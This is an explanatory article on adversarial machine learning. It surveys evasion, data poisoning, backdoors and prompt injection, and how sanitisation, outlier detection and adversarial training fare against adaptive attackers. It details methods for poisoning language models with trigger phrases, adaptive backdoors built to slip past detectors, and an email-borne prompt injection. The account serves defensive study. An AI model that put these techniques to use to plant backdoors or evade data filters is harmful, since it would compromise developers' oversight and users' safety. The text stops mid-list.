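# Adversarial training, input sanitisation and outlier detection: the standard defences of machine learning and how they fare against adaptive attackers

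## Attacks on learned models and the three standard defences

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and how to withstand them. Attackers include spammers who pad their messages with innocent words and people who hide commands in web pages that a chatbot will later read. The three main families of defence all address a weakness in how models learn from examples. In adversarial training, defenders train the model on attacks. In sanitisation, they remove or alter suspect material before the model trains on it or reads it. In outlier detection, they flag data that are improbable under a statistical description of normal data.

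### Learning from examples, and the assumption behind it

A classifier assigns an input, such as an email or an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. To build one, a developer collects n examples xᵢ with their correct labels yᵢ and chooses a loss L, a number that is small when the model's output fits the label and large when it does not. A training algorithm then searches for the parameters θ that make the average loss smallest:

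minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The developer next measures the model's accuracy on test examples kept out of training. This figure is a reliable forecast of accuracy on future inputs only if the training examples, test examples and future inputs are all independent draws from the same probability distribution. If they are, a spam filter that sorts 98% of a large test set correctly will sort about 98% of next month's mail correctly.

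Spammers disguise the words that a filter penalises and insert words that are common in legitimate mail, so new spam differs from the spam the filter was trained on. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, though the paper dates from 2013) starts from the point that ordinary performance figures are not enough to assess a system whose inputs an adversary picks in response to it. One reason is that an average over natural data gives almost no weight to inputs that almost never occur naturally. Training therefore hardly constrains the model on those inputs, and an attacker can construct them by hand. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) likened such a model to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data but a sham elsewhere. An attacker who can write some of the training examples can also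 attack the model by changing the data over which the average is taken.

### The main classes of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies these attacks in a reference report, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2). The current edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, appeared in March 2025. It separates attacks on predictive systems, such as classifiers, from attacks on generative ones, such as chatbots. Within each group, it sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to make a system unavailable, to make it give wrong or hostile outputs (an integrity violation) or to extract private information. Generative systems have a fourth, which is to get round the owner's restrictions on a model's use. The three standard defences mostly address attacks on availability and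 integrity.

*Evasion* happens after training. The attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, and this altered input is called an adversarial example. In one of the first physical cases, researchers printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system miss the wearer or mistake them for somebody else.

In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker plants or alters examples during training so that the finished model misbehaves. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues showed how to ruin a spam filter by feeding it spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail. Outside the laboratory, poisoning has mostly hit systems that keep learning from what users send them. The best-known example in the NIST taxonomy is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew less than 24 hours after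 its release in 2016. The taxonomy also lists campaigns of millions of emails aimed at Gmail's spam classifier.

A *backdoor* is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Gu and colleagues built the first one, BadNets, in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to connect the patch with that class, and then assigned any image with the patch to it. Vassilev and colleagues note that this is the only class of attack that requires some control over both the training data and the later inputs.

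*Prompt injection* targets language models that read outside material. An attacker might send an email containing instructions, and an assistant built into the recipient's mail program might obey them and forward private messages to the attacker. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through one channel, as text, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. SQL injection has exploited a similar confusion in database software for decades. Vassilev and colleagues call the email case *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases in which the user types the hostile instructions.

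### From spam filters to image classifiers

Serious research on evasion began with spam. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek in 2005, attacked linear filters, which add up a weight for each word. According to *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), these studies showed that a few carefully chosen changes to an email could easily deceive such a filter. For some years it remained plausible that more complicated, non-linear models would resist evasion better.

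Biggio and colleagues tested that hope on software that detects malicious PDF files. They took 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and represented each by how often it contained each of about 100 structural keywords. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break it, whereas adding one is easy, so they let the attacker only add keywords. Adding between 5 and 10 keywords was nearly always enough to evade a linear detector set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. The attacker raised the count of the keyword whose weight helped most until it reached its cap, then went on to the next. An attacker with no access to the detector's parameters or training data did nearly as well by collecting 100 files, having the detector label them, training a substitute on those labels and attacking the substitute.

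Neural networks initially looked much safer in the same experiment because the attack often stalled. It followed the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input lowers the detector's score fastest, and for many malicious files the network's score was too flat for the search to make progress. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that steered the search towards places where legitimate files are common, and the attack succeeded against the networks too. This was an early, naturally occurring case of gradient masking, in which gradients become useless to an attack although the model is no more robust. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this work with the first demonstration that non-linear malware detectors can fail under attack, contrary to an earlier report.

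At about the same time, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the problem in deep networks for images and coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a wrong class of their choosing, while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. They altered a series of unrelated photographs so that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every one an ostrich. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

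Szegedy and colleagues reported two further results that matter for defence. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Much smaller changes of about 0.06, chosen against that particular model, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Some of the altered images also fooled other networks, including networks trained on separate data. Examples made against one model caused errors on another at rates from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair, and this transfer was common enough that hiding a model's parameters could not count as protection.

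In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) later connected the two lines of work, which had developed largely separately in computer security and deep learning.

### Why many tiny changes make a large one

A linear classifier reproduces the gap between random and chosen changes. It computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where a positive score means one class and a negative score the other. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may change each value by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. This is eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale and is hard to notice.

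The attacker pushes the score down by lowering every value with a positive weight and raising every value with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314, so all 3,072 changes together lower it by about 0.96.

If the direction of each change is instead chosen by coin toss, the contributions stay the same size but mostly cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.000314, or about 0.017. The chosen perturbation is about 55 times as strong as the random one, although it changes each value by the same amount.

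Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that, in general, the worst-case shift is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of input values, n. It grows in proportion to n, whereas the random shift grows only with √n, so inputs with many dimensions favour the attacker. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that moving every value by 2|s| divided by the sum of the absolute weights turns a score s into exactly −s. In the example that sum is 30.72, so turning a score of 0.4 into −0.4 takes a change of 0.026 per value, which is within the attacker's allowance.

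Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images perturbed in the worst direction with ε = 0.25. That is a large perturbation, but people could still read the digits. The same reasoning explains why training on random noise gives little protection. A network trained on all ten digits without any defence misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Networks trained on randomly perturbed images did about as badly, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% depending on the kind of noise.

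The linear account is less certain for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that ordinary inputs and their adversarial versions did not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that the network was more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The arithmetic still proves that a simple linear model can be vulnerable, but it does not fully explain why deep networks are.

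### Writing down the attacker

Whether a model is robust depends on what the attacker wants, knows and may change. A threat model states these things in advance. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) warns that the term may be misunderstood, because researchers in this field use it much as cryptographers do, for a declared set of assumptions about the adversary, while other security specialists may take it to mean a description of threats they have observed. The table gives threat models for the PDF detector that Biggio and colleagues attacked and for the email assistant.

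| | PDF malware detector | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Have a malicious file pass as legitimate, by as wide a margin as possible | Have the assistant forward private mail |
| Knowledge | Either everything, or only the features, the type of model and the detector's answers on 100 files | No access to the model's parameters |
| Capability | Add keywords to the file, never remove them | Send the user an email |
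| Budget | Up to 50 added keywords | No obvious distance; any text that fits in a message |

The goal includes "by as wide a margin as possible" because a defender could stop a file that barely evades detection by moving the threshold slightly. The budget, ε for images and a count of keywords for PDFs, represents how much the attacker is able to change or how much change a victim would fail to notice. Nobody has an equally natural measure of distance for text that a language model reads, so defences built around a budget are hard to transfer to it.

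Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the defence. Cryptographers have long followed the same rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Vassilev and colleagues concede that full, or white-box, knowledge is a very strong assumption, and that black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs, are the most practical. They justify the stronger assumption as a test against the worst case. The PDF experiment gives a more practical reason. An outsider with 100 labelled files did almost as well as an insider, so secrecy gave very little protection. Vassilev and colleagues also bluntly describe the field's record of publishing defences that withstood weak attackers but were broken by stronger ones soon after.

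Real attackers often use cruder methods than this. One study that Vassilev and colleagues cite examined 4,600 web pages on which a commercial phishing detector was uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing any gradients. A defence that stops only such attackers still has some value, but its owner should not expect it to hold against more capable ones. Testing it against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, shows how much protection would remain.

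### Where the defences act, and how to score them

The three families of defence apply at different stages of a model's life, which runs from data collection through training to use. In sanitisation, the developer searches the collected data for planted examples and discards them. A filter can also sanitise inputs during use, stripping or rewriting them before they reach the model. In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples while the model is being trained and teaches it their correct labels. Outlier detection can pick out suspicious training examples, and is often how the data is sanitised, or it can flag suspicious inputs when the model is in use.

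Adversarial training relies on future attacks resembling the ones in training, while outlier detection and much of sanitisation rely on attacks looking unlike normal data. Biggio and colleagues had in effect already built an attack on that second assumption, by adding a term to their search that rewarded a malicious file for resembling legitimate ones. Vassilev and colleagues name three approaches that have proved resilient against evasion, and adversarial training is the only standard defence among them. The other two are randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that no change within the budget can alter the answer. All three require extra computation and involve some trade-off with accuracy.

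*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. It shows how much worse a defence makes the model for ordinary users. *Robust accuracy* is the share that the model still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Ideally it would count only inputs that the model gets right under every permitted change, but a tester can usually try only the changes that a particular attack finds. A better attack can therefore lower the figure, so a published robust accuracy is normally an upper bound. Linear models are an exception, because the worst change is known exactly. The classifier of 3s and 7s had a clean accuracy of 98.4% and a robust accuracy of 1% at ε = 0.25, and no other attack within that budget could lower the robust accuracy further.

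*Attack success rate* is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. If a tester attacks only inputs that the model first classified correctly, and counts any error as a success, robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. With a clean accuracy of 90% and an attack success rate of 50%, robust accuracy is 45%. Success rates are more useful where there is no budget to state, as with prompt injection, and for backdoors. A developer can usually notice poisoning that degrades a whole model from its ordinary performance figures, but a model with a good backdoor scores normally on every clean test and fails only on inputs that carry the trigger.

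For any defence that rejects inputs or discards data, the tester also needs the false-positive rate (the share of harmless items the defence wrongly flags), because a detector that flags everything catches every attack. Biggio and colleagues therefore fixed this rate at 0.5% before counting how many malicious files got through.

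## Removing poisoned examples from training data

Defenders sanitise training data before they train the model. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, a chapter of an open textbook from eCampusOntario, gives the usual argument that a poisoned example has to differ from the rest of the data, because otherwise it would not change the model. The defender can therefore look for examples that differ and remove them. This works only if poisoned examples are rare, since the defender seldom has a clean copy of the data and must work out what is normal from the poisoned dataset.

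### Testing what each example does to the model

The most direct approach is to measure the harm each example causes. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, along with an attack that taught SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Their simplest attack email contained an English dictionary of 98,568 words. About 100 of these emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless. The attack was conspicuous, because dictionary emails making up 2% of the messages contained about seven times as many words as all the other mail combined.

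Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new email before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw a small training set and a separate validation set at random from the mail already collected. Nelson and colleagues used 20 and 50 emails.
2. Train the filter on the small set with and without the new email.
3. Compare the two filters' accuracy on the validation emails.
4. Repeat with fresh random draws, five in all, and reject the email if including it makes the filter substantially worse on average.

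Nelson and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the effect of the dictionary attack. That is the easiest case for RONI, because one dictionary email does visible damage to a filter trained on 20 messages. The same paper describes a focused attack, in which a dishonest contractor sends spam containing the names of a rival's company, products and staff so that the filter will block the rival's bid. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the words in the target message changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. RONI is poorly suited to stopping this attack, because the validation set is unlikely to contain anything like the rival's bid. RONI misses backdoors for a similar reason, as they do no harm on emails without the trigger. It also misses poisoned emails that do damage only in large numbers, because it tests one email at a time.

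Testing each candidate example by retraining the model takes at least five short training runs, or at least 50,000 for a set of 10,000 emails. This is practical for SpamBayes, which trains by counting words, but not for large neural networks, so most later methods filter examples by their position relative to the rest of the data.

### Measuring distance from the class centre

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two such rules for classifiers with two classes. The defender proceeds as follows:

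1. Average the feature vectors of each class y to get its centre, μ_y.
2. Apply the *sphere* rule: discard any example x whose distance from its own class centre, ‖x − μ_y‖, exceeds a radius r_y.
3. Apply the *slab* rule: project x onto the line that joins the two centres, and discard it if it lies too far from its own centre along that line.
4. Train on whatever remains.

The sphere rule applies the same limit in every direction, but movement along the line between the classes most often confuses a classifier, so the slab rule limits distance along that line. Both rules rely on harmful poisoned examples lying further out than clean data and being too few to move the centres.

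Suppose the sphere rule allows a radius of 10 and 3% of the points in a class are poison. The attacker places all the poison in the same direction from the centre, just inside the radius, so the rule flags none of it. The clean points still average to the old centre, so the poison moves the class mean by 0.03 × 10 = 0.3. If the defender computes the centre from the poisoned data, the poison is only 9.7 from the new centre and looks slightly more normal than before.

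A shift of 0.3 is negligible if the class centres are 20 apart, but it is almost a third of the distance between them if they are 1 apart.

Steinhardt and colleagues turned this intuition into a bound on the damage from any attack that adds a fraction ε of poisoned points (here ε is a share of the data and not the size of a perturbation). Write F for the region that the rules allow, n for the number of clean examples and ℓ for the loss on one example. The defender's worst loss is then at most about

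min over θ of: (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any point in F)

For a fixed model θ, the attacker's best strategy is to put all the poison at the allowed point where θ does worst, which is why the second term is so simple. The algorithm alternates between finding that point and adjusting θ to fit it better. The points found at each step together make up a real attack, so the defender gets both an upper bound on the damage and an example of how close an attacker can come to that bound.

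The bound holds only for convex losses, which rules out deep networks. It also assumes that the model does about as well on test data as on clean training data, and that discarding unusual clean points does little harm. Computing the bound requires a clean data set, so it is useful for judging a removal rule at the design stage.

The results varied widely between data sets. Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the true class centres, which no real defender knows. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and on photographs of dogs and fish, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The certified limits on the error were 7% and 10%. On IMDB film reviews, which the classifier had to sort into positive and negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have 89,527 word features, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so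 the allowed region is very large while the class centres are close together. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) also attributes IMDB's vulnerability to poorly separated classes and to the unusually large effect poison can have on them.

Estimating the centres from the poisoned data weakened the defence. The two image tasks stayed safe with up to 5% poison. At 30%, the attacker could move the centres enough to rotate the slab, so the defence accepted poisoned examples from far outside the original region. The error on the digits then reached 40%, compared with a limit of 7% for a defender who knew the true centres.

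### Poison designed to pass the filter

An attacker who adds poisoned examples equal to only 3% of the clean data can still do a great deal of damage on the harder data sets. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five common detection rules at once. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. The defender discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class and trained a linear classifier.

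| Rule | What the defender discards | How the poison survives |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Points far from their class centre | The attacker searches only inside the radius |
| Slab | Points far from their centre along the line between classes | The attacker searches only inside the slab |
| Loss | Points that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Clustered poison gives the model a reason to fit it |
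| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | Points that stick out of the few directions in which most of the data varies | A cluster can make its own direction one of those few |
| Nearest neighbours | Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Poisoned points are one another's neighbours |

An attacker loses almost nothing by clustering the poisoned points. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common kinds of linear classifier and a fixed allowed region of suitable shape, the attacker can match the result of any set of poisoned points using copies of just two, one in each class. Deleting exact duplicates helps the defender little, because the attacker can add slight noise to each copy.

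Their fastest attack works backwards from the model the attacker wants. The attacker first trains a model on the clean data plus some test examples with their labels reversed. This produces "decoy" parameters that fit the clean training data well but do badly on the test data. Training settles where the gradients of the loss cancel out, so the attacker then solves for allowed poisoned points whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at the decoy parameters. On a spam data set built from Enron emails, this attack took 27 seconds on two processor cores to reach an error of 17%. A more conventional attack that followed the gradient of the test loss took 286 minutes, even with a graphics card.

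The strongest attack raised the test error on Enron from 3% to 24%, with about 124 added emails, and on IMDB from 12% to 29%, even against whichever of the five rules worked best. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried defeated all five rules, so a defender who had tested only against those would have concluded that sanitisation worked. One older method took the sphere and slab rules into account, but the loss rule kept the test error on Enron to 10%.

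The attacker had some advantages that a real one might lack, above all knowledge of the test set. The attacks generally still worked when the attacker guessed wrongly how the defender had trained the model, although the loss rule then caught more of the poison. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that did not have to match any grammatical sentence, so a person reading them might have noticed something wrong. The attack that Koh and colleagues ran on the digits again caused no appreciable rise in error. A defender can use these rules with some confidence where the classes are far apart, which is also where an accurate classifier is easiest to build.

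### Estimating the mean by iterative filtering

In the calculation with a radius of 10, the poison was at an ordinary distance from the centre but in an unusual direction. Suppose the class has 80 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean point lies about 9 from the centre because many small deviations add up, so a radius of 10 discards only about 6% of clean points. Poison that lies 10 from the centre in a single direction passes the filter, although it is ten standard deviations out in that direction.

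Statisticians have worked on estimation with outliers since the 1960s. According to *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018), however, every computationally efficient method for data with many dimensions could until recently tolerate only a negligible share of outliers. Diakonikolas and colleagues helped change that with *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), which introduced iterative filtering. A follow-up, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), reduces it to a short recipe, which for a mean runs roughly as follows:

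1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what clean data would have, stop and report the ordinary mean.
3. Otherwise, find a cut-off in that direction beyond which there are more points than clean data could plausibly produce, and discard the points beyond it.
4. Go back to step 1.

In the example, the variance in the poisoned direction is 0.97 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.03 × 10² ≈ 3.9, compared with 1 for clean data. A cut-off at five standard deviations removes all the poison and almost no clean points. To avoid removal, the attacker has to move the poison much closer to the clean data, where each point shifts the mean less. The proof of correctness depends on showing that every pass leaves a set closer to the original clean sample than the one before.

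*Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering* (2019) gives a typical guarantee. For data from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and a mean that is zero in most coordinates, the error in the estimated mean is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε), where ε is the fraction of poisoned examples. At ε = 0.03, that is about 0.056 times the constant. This bound does not grow with the number of dimensions, whereas the damage possible under the sphere rule does, because the sphere's radius has to grow to include clean points.

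Filtering takes longer than averaging. For n points in d dimensions, the original filtering algorithm takes roughly n × d² time, according to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), while later versions come close to the n × d needed to compute an ordinary mean.

The harder requirement is knowing how clean data would vary. The 2017 paper assumes only a limit on the variance instead of a normal distribution, but the defender still needs such a limit, and a real class of images or emails may contain several distinct groups. Steinhardt and colleagues also objected that such results describe the error's general behaviour without giving a usable number for a particular data set.

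### Finding backdoors in a model's internal features

The idea of looking for a suspicious direction carried over to backdoors. A small patch on an image barely alters its pixels, so poisoned images do not stand out in the raw data. A network that has learned the backdoor, though, has to react strongly to the patch, because the patch alone decides the answer. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for traces of this reaction in the network's internal features, the numbers that one of its later layers computes for each image. Their defence has five steps:

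1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, collect the features of all its training images and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each image by the square of its position along that direction, and discard the highest scores. The number to discard is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

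Tran and colleagues proved that this method separates poisoned from clean examples if the squared distance between the two groups' average features is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction and ε is the share of poison in the class. At 5% poison, the guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart. Rarer poison requires a larger gap because it contributes less to the overall variance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with smaller gaps.

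The filter was tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In one run, 500 images of aeroplanes were added to the training data, each with one altered pixel and the label "bird". The trained network labelled 89.8% of test aeroplanes with the same alteration as birds. The filter removed all but seven of the poisoned images, and after retraining the rate fell to 1.5%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. Other runs gave similar results.

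The defender loses clean data. If the defender expects 250 poisoned images, the procedure discards 375 images from every class, or 3,750 in all, of which at least 3,500 are harmless.

The method fails if the attacker can keep the poisoned features close to the clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports an early case in which 100 poisoned images with no visible trigger were mixed with 800 clean ones. The defender knew which class to search and flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of those were poisoned.

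Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, then built attacks to remove the separation between poisoned and clean features. The attacker puts the trigger on a set of images but changes the labels of only some of them. The network can no longer rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with what the image shows, which mixes the poisoned features with the clean ones. Because this would normally weaken the backdoor, the attacker uses faint or partial triggers in the training data, different ones in different images, and saves the full-strength trigger for the attack itself.

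They tried two versions on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images, or 0.3% of a standard training set. *Adaptive-Blend* cuts a trigger picture into pieces and fades a random half of them into each image, and *Adaptive-Patch* adds one of four semi-transparent patches. The table compares them with two ordinary attacks. SPECTRE, a later defence that applies more refined robust statistics to the same kind of features, was the strongest of the four defences tested.

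| | BadNets | Blend | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, no defence | 99.9% | 89.0% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Poison removed by spectral signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Attack success rate afterwards | 1.3% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
| Poison removed by SPECTRE | 100% | 96.4% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Attack success rate afterwards | 0.8% | 5.7% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

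SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison in all six non-adaptive attacks that Qi and colleagues tested, so a test using only those attacks would have made it look almost perfect. The adaptive attacks needed both of their components to work. When the attacker changed the label of every example containing the trigger, instead of leaving some labels correct, SPECTRE caught 67% of the Adaptive-Blend poison, and the attack's success rate after retraining fell to 9%.

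When Qi and colleagues used the true labels to find the best dividing line between poisoned and clean features, the two groups still differed somewhat. The attacks became much easier to detect when 1,000 images were mislabelled. A better detector might therefore still catch them, but an attacker can respond by poisoning fewer images.

### Poison in language-model training

Developers pretrain language models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anybody can publish. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

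Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models process and generate). The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

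The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Rules that discard a fixed share of the data work poorly when so little of it is poisoned. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, which average 1,680 tokens, the largest model's training set would hold about 155 million documents. Discarding the most unusual 5% would remove nearly 8 million documents to catch 250. The poison would also barely change statistics such as the mean or variance.

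The experiment did not test whether a filter would catch the poison, and these documents would probably be easy to find, since little else on the web looks like hundreds of random tokens in a row. Souly and colleagues also built a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, a change that appears in plenty of innocent text. Further training on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that commercial models go through, and earlier studies of that question are inconclusive.

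A filter may be unable to recognise harmful data by its content. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding by Cloud and colleagues, who called the effect "subliminal learning". They told one model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes became fond of cats too, although a person or program checking the numbers for references to cats would have found nothing to remove. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B.

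The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original parameters unchanged. If that is right, developers who train all of a model's parameters may be at less risk. This explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### Limiting what any one example can do

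A defender can also give up trying to recognise poison and limit its influence instead. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this by voting:

1. Assign each training example to one of k groups with a hash function, a fixed calculation on the example's own content.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Have all k models classify each new input, and return the answer with the most votes.

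Because the hash depends only on the example itself, a new example goes into one group and leaves the others unchanged, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 250 models classify an image, with 150 votes for "7" and 80 for "1". Each vote that moves from "7" to "1" narrows the gap of 70 by two, so the attacker must corrupt at least 35 models to force a tie. No set of 34 insertions can change the answer. Altering an existing example amounts to deleting it from one group and inserting it in another, so it can change two votes, and the guarantee covers half as many alterations.

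This defence assumes only that poison is rare, not that it lies apart from clean data. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples on MNIST, the standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and against nine on CIFAR-10.

To survive 500 insertions, the winning class needs a lead of about 1,000 votes, which requires at least 1,000 models, each trained on 60 digits or fewer. Handwritten digits are simple enough to learn from so few examples. Harder tasks need more examples per model, which leaves fewer models and a weaker guarantee. Each prediction also requires running all k models instead of one.

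Splitting the training data among many models looks impractical for language models. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 poisoned documents would take at least 500 models. If the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model were split among 500 models, each would get about 520 million. By their rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model of 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original.

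*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that much of this drawback may be unavoidable. If its conjecture is true, partitioning comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that the models in the vote learn from as few examples as any method can. Substantially stronger guarantees would then require models that need less data to learn the task.

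## Adversarial training of image classifiers

Cleaning the training data does not stop evasion, in which an attacker alters the images given to a trained classifier so that it misclassifies them. Adversarial training addresses this by including attacked images in the training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version in 2014. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method the form that most later work builds on.

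### Minimising the worst-case loss

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training examples as they stand. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst version of each example that the attacker is allowed to make:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

Here δ is the change to the input and S is the set of permitted changes. For images, S usually contains every change that alters each pixel value by at most ε, a limit on the ℓ∞ distance. The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, while the developer solves the minimisation outside them. Objectives of this kind go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

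If the maximum loss in the brackets is small for an image, no permitted change can fool the model on that image, whatever method the attacker uses. Many earlier defences targeted particular attacks and gave no such guarantee. But the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within S, and nobody can search them all. In practice, developers approximate the maximum with the strongest attack they have the compute to run, so a stronger attack may still fool the model.

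### From one gradient step to a full training loop

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. FGSM keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

A linear classifier with two inputs shows how FGSM works. Suppose the weights are (2, −1), the input is (0.6, 0.4) and the correct label is +1. The margin, which is the score multiplied by the label, is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.8. It is positive, so the classifier is right. With ε = 0.3, FGSM lowers the first input to 0.3 and raises the second to 0.7. The margin becomes 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.7 = −0.1, so the classifier is wrong. In any linear model, the attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute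 weights, which here is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

The developer then trains on the altered input with its correct label. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), and a learning rate of 0.5, one update moves the weights to about (2.08, −0.82). The clean margin rises to 0.92 and the worst-case margin to 0.05, so the attack no longer works. The same update on the unaltered input would give weights of about (2.09, −0.94) and a worst-case margin of −0.03, so the attack would still work. Training on the altered input reduces the sum of the absolute weights from 3 to 2.90, while training on the unaltered input increases it to 3.03.

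For a linear model, FGSM finds the exact worst case because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, and one long step can miss the peak. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. The full training loop runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget ε.
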